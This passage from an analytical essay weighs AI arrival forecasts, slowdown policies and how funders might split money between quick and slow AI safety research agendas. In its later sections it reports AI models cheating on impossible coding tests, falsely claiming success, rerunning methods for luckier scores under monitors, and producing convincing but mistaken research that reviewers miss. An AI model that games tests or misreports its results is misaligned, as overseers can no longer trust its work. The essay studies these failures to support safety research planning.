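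The test is too strict when applied to each person's work. It would rule out Ord's book, which would come too late if AI arrived in 2027, and perhaps a campaign built entirely around a deadline in the next 12 months. It works better for a community, which can back both. Some work on Jurkovic's list passes the test by itself, such as measuring how companies divide their computing between research and other uses. Anyone enforcing a pause would need those measurements in 2027, and they would still be useful in 2035.

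There was still evidence for late arrival after November. Naam found AI much less reliable on real research than on benchmarks, and Mother Jones reported that even within the AI safety community, most people still expected the extreme risks to be a few years away. This disagreement supports Ord's case for a wide range. However, forecasters have recently tended to underestimate progress, which is a reason to move the range earlier without making it much narrower. How far it moves matters a lot for slow projects. If the chance of arrival within five years were 80% instead of 20%, Ord's book would keep only a fifth of its value, so it would have to be five times as good as the best quick alternative to be worth writing.

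### What a slowdown would achieve

The November forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown, so they describe what a pause would be meant to prevent, but not how long a particular policy would delay AI or whether the delay would make it safer. They also overstate the chance of early arrival for anyone who thinks a slowdown might happen. If automated research has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown, and there is a 25% chance of a slowdown that rules this out, the overall chance is 0.75 × 60%, or 45%. The 45% is the relevant figure for a student deciding whether to start a long degree, while a campaigner deciding whether to seek a slowdown needs the 60% and an estimate of what the slowdown would do.

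Estimating the delay requires a model of the policy. In late November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one. Lifland (2026) calculated in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that this would delay the Superhuman AI Researcher by a median of about two months and TED-AI by three and a half to five months. He generously assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model. Amodei had committed Anthropic to trying a 14-day wait, which would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively if the company kept it up throughout takeoff.

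Other measures would cause delays much shorter than the measures themselves. By the same calculations, starting a large training run six weeks late would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because research would continue in the meantime. Lifland thought this was a slight underestimate and described the waiting-period results as very uncertain. The results also come from the group whose model had just failed to predict the acceleration at Anthropic.

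A delay reduces risk only if people use the time well. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes the ability to restrain AI development from progress on making AI safe and from the ability to judge how dangerous it is. A pause uses the first and can be wasted without the other two. McAleese guessed that each year of safety research lowers the risk by one percentage point, and at that rate a five-month delay would lower it by less than half a point. Christiano's case for slowing down depends on reducing risk much faster than that, by using the time to finish security and oversight work that companies could otherwise leave undone.

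Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much time is enough to make powerful AI safe. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because AI has great benefits. He believes companies can build it safely. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. The American lead over China is far shorter than that, so he wants a pause followed by an international deal. Forecasting when powerful AI will arrive can't resolve this disagreement, because they differ on how hard the safety problem is and what other countries would do.

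ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. An American slowdown would give them less to copy, so the article concludes that moderate limits would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it. That weakens one objection to a short slowdown, but it doesn't show that the United States could slow down alone for the many years Lifland has in mind.

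He and his colleagues described such a long delay in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029 and hold back superintelligence until 2040. The group recommends the agreement but doesn't expect it to happen. In the same document, it forecasts that AI companies will probably build AI smarter than humans within one to ten years.

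## Choosing between research agendas

After deciding how fast to spend and which arrival dates to prepare for, a funder still has to choose which research to fund. Some AI safety research could be useful within a year, while other work may take decades but address a deeper problem. An arrival forecast helps compare the two by giving the chance that each will produce results in time, but it doesn't estimate how much those results would be worth.

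### What the comparison needs

A research agenda is a programme of work with a common goal, and its payoff time is how long it needs before anyone can use its results. A funder also has to estimate the agenda's chance of success, the value of success if it comes in time, and how much one more researcher or dollar would add. For one more researcher,

value added = chance of being in time × increase in the chance of success × value of success

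The middle term depends heavily on how many people already work on the agenda. Suppose each doubling of the number of researchers raises the chance of success by five percentage points. One more person then adds about 0.35 points in a field of 20 people, but only 0.036 points in a field of 200. If everything else is equal, joining the small field does about ten times as much good, an advantage that can outweigh a large difference in payoff time.

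### Two agendas, three forecasts

Suppose agenda X will be ready in June 2027 and agenda Y in January 2030, and each is useful only if it is ready before the Automated Coder arrives. The percentiles that Lifland and colleagues published in August 2026 give each agenda's chance of being ready in time.

Lifland's 10th percentile for the arrival of the Automated Coder was June 2027 and his median was January 2030, so X has a 90% chance of being in time and Y has a 50% chance. Kokotajlo's percentiles fall on other dates, so the chances under his forecast have to be estimated by drawing straight lines between them. June 2027 is halfway between his 10th percentile (January 2027) and his median (November 2027), so the Automated Coder has a 30% chance of having already arrived and X has a 70% chance of being in time. January 2030 is 26 months into the 29-month gap between his median and his 90th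 percentile (April 2030), so Y has a 14% chance.

The break-even ratio is how many times as valuable as X Y has to be, counting everything except timing:

break-even ratio = chance that X is in time ÷ chance that Y is in time

| Forecaster | X in time | Y in time | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 90% | 50% | 1.8 |
| Halstead | 82% | 40% | 2.0 |
| Kokotajlo | 70% | 14% | 5.0 |

If agenda Y is three times as valuable as agenda X, Y is the better choice under Lifland's forecast (0.5 × 3 = 1.5, against 0.9 for X), but X is better under Kokotajlo's (0.7, against 0.14 × 3 = 0.42 for Y). The two forecasts give opposite rankings whenever Y is between 1.8 and 5 times as valuable as X, even though both forecasters use the same model.

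Halstead's row shows that drawing a straight line between percentiles can overstate Y's probability. His median was January 2029 and his 90th percentile January 2050, so a straight line would give Y 48%. But he separately put the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 at 60%, which leaves only 40%. The line misses that his distribution puts more probability just after the median than decades later. Kokotajlo's 14% may be slightly too high for the same reason, though the correct figure can't be below the 10% he left for dates after April 2030. At 10%, the break-even ratio would be 7.

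X might be a set of evaluations that test whether current AI models deceive their users or can do dangerous things. Y might be agent foundations, the mathematical theory of what it means for a system to have goals, make decisions or reason about itself. Both dates are assumptions made for the example, and the theory may not be finished by January 2030. If it took until January 2050, it would have a 10% chance under Halstead's forecast and would have to be worth about eight times as much as the evaluations.

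### Whether the milestone is the deadline

The Automated Coder is a convenient deadline because forecasters publish dates for it, but research can still be useful after AI takes over coding. Lifland thought there was only a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow within a year. If safety research stayed useful for a year after the Automated Coder arrived, X would certainly be in time. Y's chance of being in time would rise to about 66% on Lifland's forecast and 31% on Kokotajlo's, and the break-even ratios would fall to 1.5 and 3.3.

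Each agenda also has its own deadline. A test for dangerous abilities has to exist before a company decides whether to release a model, while a theory of how to align superintelligence has to exist before anyone builds it. The latest possible deadline is what thezvi calls the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. The AI Futures Project publishes percentiles for its milestones, but nobody does so for the point of no return.

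*Timelines to what? A proposal*, from the blog Multiplier, suggests replacing a single deadline with a spread of dates on which people will make the most important decisions about AI. It uses rough figures from Ryan Greenblatt, who put 15% of the importance before 2029, 25% in 2029 to 2032, 20% in 2033 to 2036 and 40% later. His forecasts for AI itself are earlier, and he sees about an even chance that AI research will be fully automated by March 2031.

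This approach penalizes slow research much less. If importance is spread evenly within each period, starting in January 2027, X would be ready for 97% of the total importance and Y for 79%, so the break-even ratio is only 1.2.

Multiplier then adjusts for leverage. It weights the years before 2029 three times as heavily as those from 2029 to 2036, and later years a third as heavily, but warns that these weights may be completely wrong. The shares become 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%. X is then ready for 91% of what matters and Y for 50%, which brings the break-even ratio back to 1.8. So the weights matter about as much here as the choice of deadline.

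The calculation also assumes that results stay useful once they are ready. Tests written for the models of 2027 may need replacing by 2033, which would count against X. Y may also prove less useful because, as the blog points out, researchers planning for a late arrival have to guess what AI development will look like by then, and they may guess wrong.

### Uncertain payoff times and changing forecasts

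Forecasters have put far more work into arrival dates than into payoff times, which are usually a researcher's guess. Uncertainty about the payoff time can strengthen the case for a slow agenda. Suppose Y is equally likely to be ready in January 2028, 2030 or 2032. On Kokotajlo's forecast, its chance of being in time is 47% if it is ready in 2028, 14% in 2030 and less than 10% in 2032. The average is 20% to 24%, which lowers the break-even ratio from 5 to about 3. An early finish raises Y's chance a lot, while a late finish lowers it only slightly because Y would probably have been too late anyway.

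However, research tends to run late more often than early. If the possible dates were instead 2030, 2032 and 2034, Y's average chance would be at most 11%. Before choosing an agenda based on a timelines model, a funder would learn a lot from checking how long similar projects took.

Forecasts also change much faster than slow research matures. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues said they tentatively planned to update their forecasts every quarter. Y needs three years and five months from August 2026 to produce anything useful, and on that schedule they would update their forecasts about 13 times before then.

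A funder who followed every forecast update might never finish a slow project. One who trusted Lifland and thought Y three times as valuable as X would have chosen Y in August. In November, Lifland and colleagues moved even the later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, to 2027, so Y's chance of being in time must have fallen well below 50%. If it fell to 20% and X's fell to 80%, Y would have to be more than four times as valuable as X to be the better choice. The funder would then have to switch back to X, having paid to recruit a team that had barely started.

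### Work that moves the date

Some policy work aims to delay the milestone, so researchers cannot estimate its value using a fixed arrival date. Lifland and colleagues added training runs to their model in August, which also let them estimate the effect of policies that reduce the computing power available for AI development.

In the two-agenda example, a one-year delay has the same effect as an extra year to use the results. On Kokotajlo's forecast, the delay raises Y's chance of being in time from 14% to 31% and X's from 70% to 100%. A campaign with a 10% chance of achieving that delay would add about 1.7 percentage points to Y's chance and 3 to X's.

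A funder who ranks policy and technical research separately will miss this connection. The campaign also takes time to produce results, and a law that takes effect after the milestone can't delay it.

### Leaving research for AI to finish

So far, this section has treated research that misses its deadline as worthless. Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argued that this is a mistake. People who want AI to take over safety research will have to tell it what to work on. If somebody has developed an agenda far enough to explain its questions and early results, they can ask AI to continue it. Otherwise, they will have to rely more on AI's judgement about what is worth doing.

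On this view, even a "hopelessly incomplete" agenda has value, because it adds to the work that AI could usefully be asked to finish. Nesov thought this applied to work that people alone would need decades to make practical. His main example was agent foundations, since interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and methods for controlling untrusted AI could plausibly be useful soon anyway. The argument requires only a period in which AI can do good research and people still choose the topics, so it doesn't depend on AI arriving late.

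Readers disagreed about who would decide what research AI works on. One thought that AI would work on a neglected theory only if an AI company's leaders wanted it to or let the AI decide. That reader advised researchers to make their agendas credible to those leaders and to postpone engineering-heavy projects until AI makes engineering cheap. Another replied that company leaders would hardly matter, because competing companies sell access to models nearly as good as their best, and anyone can use those for their own research.

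That reply depends on companies continuing to sell such access. Other readers expected companies to keep most of their computing power for themselves, or to withdraw models that became too useful for cyberattacks. If progress sped up enough, a 90-day delay could also leave outsiders with much weaker AI. Some evidence now supports this worry. According to The Indian Express, staff using Anthropic's best unreleased model reported about twice the productivity gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

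One sceptic accepted that half a paper on decision theory is better than nothing, but guessed that short timelines still make such work about ten times less useful. The work also takes time away from research on existing models or policy. If the theory is wrong, giving it to AI could entrench the mistake. The sceptic also suspected that theorists liked the argument because it justified what they were already doing. Others doubted that people could trust the AI they handed the work to.

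Research on ageing suggests that AI would have most trouble replacing unfinished work that depends on data collected over many years. Much of that research follows slow changes in the body. AI could analyse the records quickly, but it couldn't go back and collect them. Pure theory doesn't need such records, so the case for starting it early depends more on AI needing direction.

### What automated researchers have managed

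In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported an experiment that tests part of Nesov's argument in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They used Claude Opus 4.8 to build automated researchers and gave them ten known problems to fix in small, openly available models. The problems included deception, agreeing with users' false beliefs, and complying with disguised harmful requests.

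For each problem, four AI agents first reviewed the published research. Five others then spent up to 48 hours inventing training methods, testing each in about half an hour on a single chip and sharing the results. A method's score on each benchmark was

share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares across three to five benchmarks, so a method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

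The automated researchers made progress on all ten problems. Their top methods also beat the untrained models on a benchmark they had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the problems, spending up to eight hours on each. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the AI, since the people couldn't test and improve their ideas, and the AI's best result came from about 150 noisy attempts.

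The most relevant test for Nesov compared 30 runs that started from one of the human ideas with 30 in which the AI chose its own direction. The two groups performed about equally well, so at least for these problems, the AI did not need a person to tell it where to start.

The AI did use earlier human work, though. Both groups read the same published research, so Chen and colleagues caution that the comparison doesn't show whether human ideas help at all. When they removed the literature review from a run on agreeing with false beliefs, the share of the gap closed fell from 29% to 21%, although this was a single run. On the same problem, 98% of the methods followed an approach that built on a 2023 paper. Published research seems to have shaped the AI's work much more than a new suggestion from an expert did.

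That gives Nesov's argument some support. If AI tends to follow the dominant literature, an agenda that nobody has written up may get little attention. But people may be able to correct this without developing the agenda themselves. In two further runs, the researchers accepted only methods that another AI judged sufficiently new. In conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the resulting method did much better on power seeking but worse on agreeing with false beliefs.

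In an early test on a far more capable model, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. The improved version scored 65% on the ten problems, compared with 72% for the released model, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training. This suggests that a somewhat weaker AI can help align a stronger one, at least on problems that people know how to measure.

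In the experiment, the automated researchers cost about $4 an hour and the human researchers received $150, so paying another person to look for fixes to measurable problems may soon add little. Building benchmarks could become more valuable, because the AI had nothing to improve without them and methods developed against only one benchmark did not generalise.

### Why theory is harder to hand over

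Agent foundations has no benchmark that shows whether a theory is right. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts can reliably recognise a correct answer, from fuzzy ones, where they may disagree. Proving a theorem is a crisp task, but deciding whether its definition of an agent is useful for understanding a real AI system is fuzzy, and people may get it wrong in systematic ways.

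The paper, from the UK's AI Security Institute, is mainly about research that looks convincing but contains mistakes nobody notices. Training AI to please human reviewers removes only the mistakes they can spot. AI may also make kinds of mistakes that people aren't used to looking for. There are already signs of the problem on hard tasks. When researchers gave models impossible coding problems, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples.

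Chen and colleagues found less cheating, in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of those involved rerunning an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. They used hidden tests and AI monitors that read the code, and they note that their AI was not trying hard to avoid detection. There are far fewer ways to catch a false result in an unfinished theory.

Physicists believed for decades in the aether, a substance that was supposed to carry light, until experiments and a better theory persuaded them to drop it. Bowkis and colleagues use this example to show that science often depends on correcting bad judgements later. AI safety researchers may not get the chance to correct theirs, because a company could deploy a powerful AI on the mistaken judgement that it is safe. An AI given a theory as mistaken as the aether could also produce a large body of consistent work that was wrong from the start.

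Their paper also counts choosing research directions among the tasks that are hard to supervise. This partly supports Nesov, since it gives people a reason not to leave that choice to AI. It also makes his plan riskier, because people would have similar trouble judging whether AI had completed the theory correctly.

A more direct test would use projects that people have already finished. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving AI the notes, code and intermediate results from partway through such a project, then comparing its progress with what people achieved. Running the test on theoretical projects that began with only a rough idea would show whether unfinished theory is worth leaving for AI to continue.

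### The example when late work keeps some value

If Y keeps a share k of its value when it is late, the break-even ratio becomes

chance that X is in time ÷ (p + k × (1 − p))

where p is the chance that Y is in time.

| Share of value Y keeps when late | Break-even ratio, Lifland | Break-even ratio, Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| 25% | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 1.2 |

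If Y keeps half of its value when late, the two forecasts lead to almost the same answer. The choice then depends far more on what Y is worth than on when the Automated Coder arrives. X could also be useful to AI, particularly if it consists of benchmarks. The result is similar if both agendas keep half of their value when late, with ratios of 1.3 and 1.5.

But half is a lot to expect from an unfinished theory. Four conditions have to hold: somebody with access to strong AI chooses to continue the theory, the AI finishes before the result is needed, people can tell whether the result is right, and the early human work made a real difference to the result. For Y to keep half of its value, each condition would need a probability of about 84%, given that the others hold. At 70% each, Y keeps about a quarter of its value, and at 50% each, only 6%.

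The 2026 evidence supports a higher share for work with clear tests than for agent foundations. Theorists can raise the share for agent foundations by writing down their open problems, explaining why they matter and saying what would count as a solution. This would help AI continue the work and help people check it.

### From a ranking to a budget

A sensible way to use a forecast is to calculate the break-even ratio before estimating how valuable each agenda is. The funder can then change the uncertain inputs one at a time. On Kokotajlo's forecast, a five-month delay to X lowers the ratio from 5 to 3.5, and finishing Y a year early lowers it to 2.3. Other changes to this example give ratios from 1.2 to 7.

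If the funder thinks Y is ten times as valuable as X, Y is the better choice throughout that range. If it thinks they are equally valuable, X is always better. In either case, a more accurate arrival date wouldn't change the decision.

A funder whose estimate is in between should usually support both agendas. The rule for dividing people between early and late arrival also works for money, with each agenda's share proportional to its chance of being in time multiplied by its value. If Y is again three times as valuable as X, it gets 63% of the budget on Lifland's forecast and 38% on Kokotajlo's. Switching forecasts therefore reverses the ranking but moves only a quarter of the budget. If Y also keeps a quarter of its value when late, its share is 68% on Lifland's forecast and 60% on Kokotajlo's.

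Splitting money between a fast and a slow agenda is less useful if an agenda needs a minimum number of people to achieve anything. A small funder may then have to choose one and leave the other to someone else. Funders of the slow agenda should commit money for several years and use new evidence about timelines to decide the next round of grants, so that the team does not have to justify its funding every time a forecast changes.
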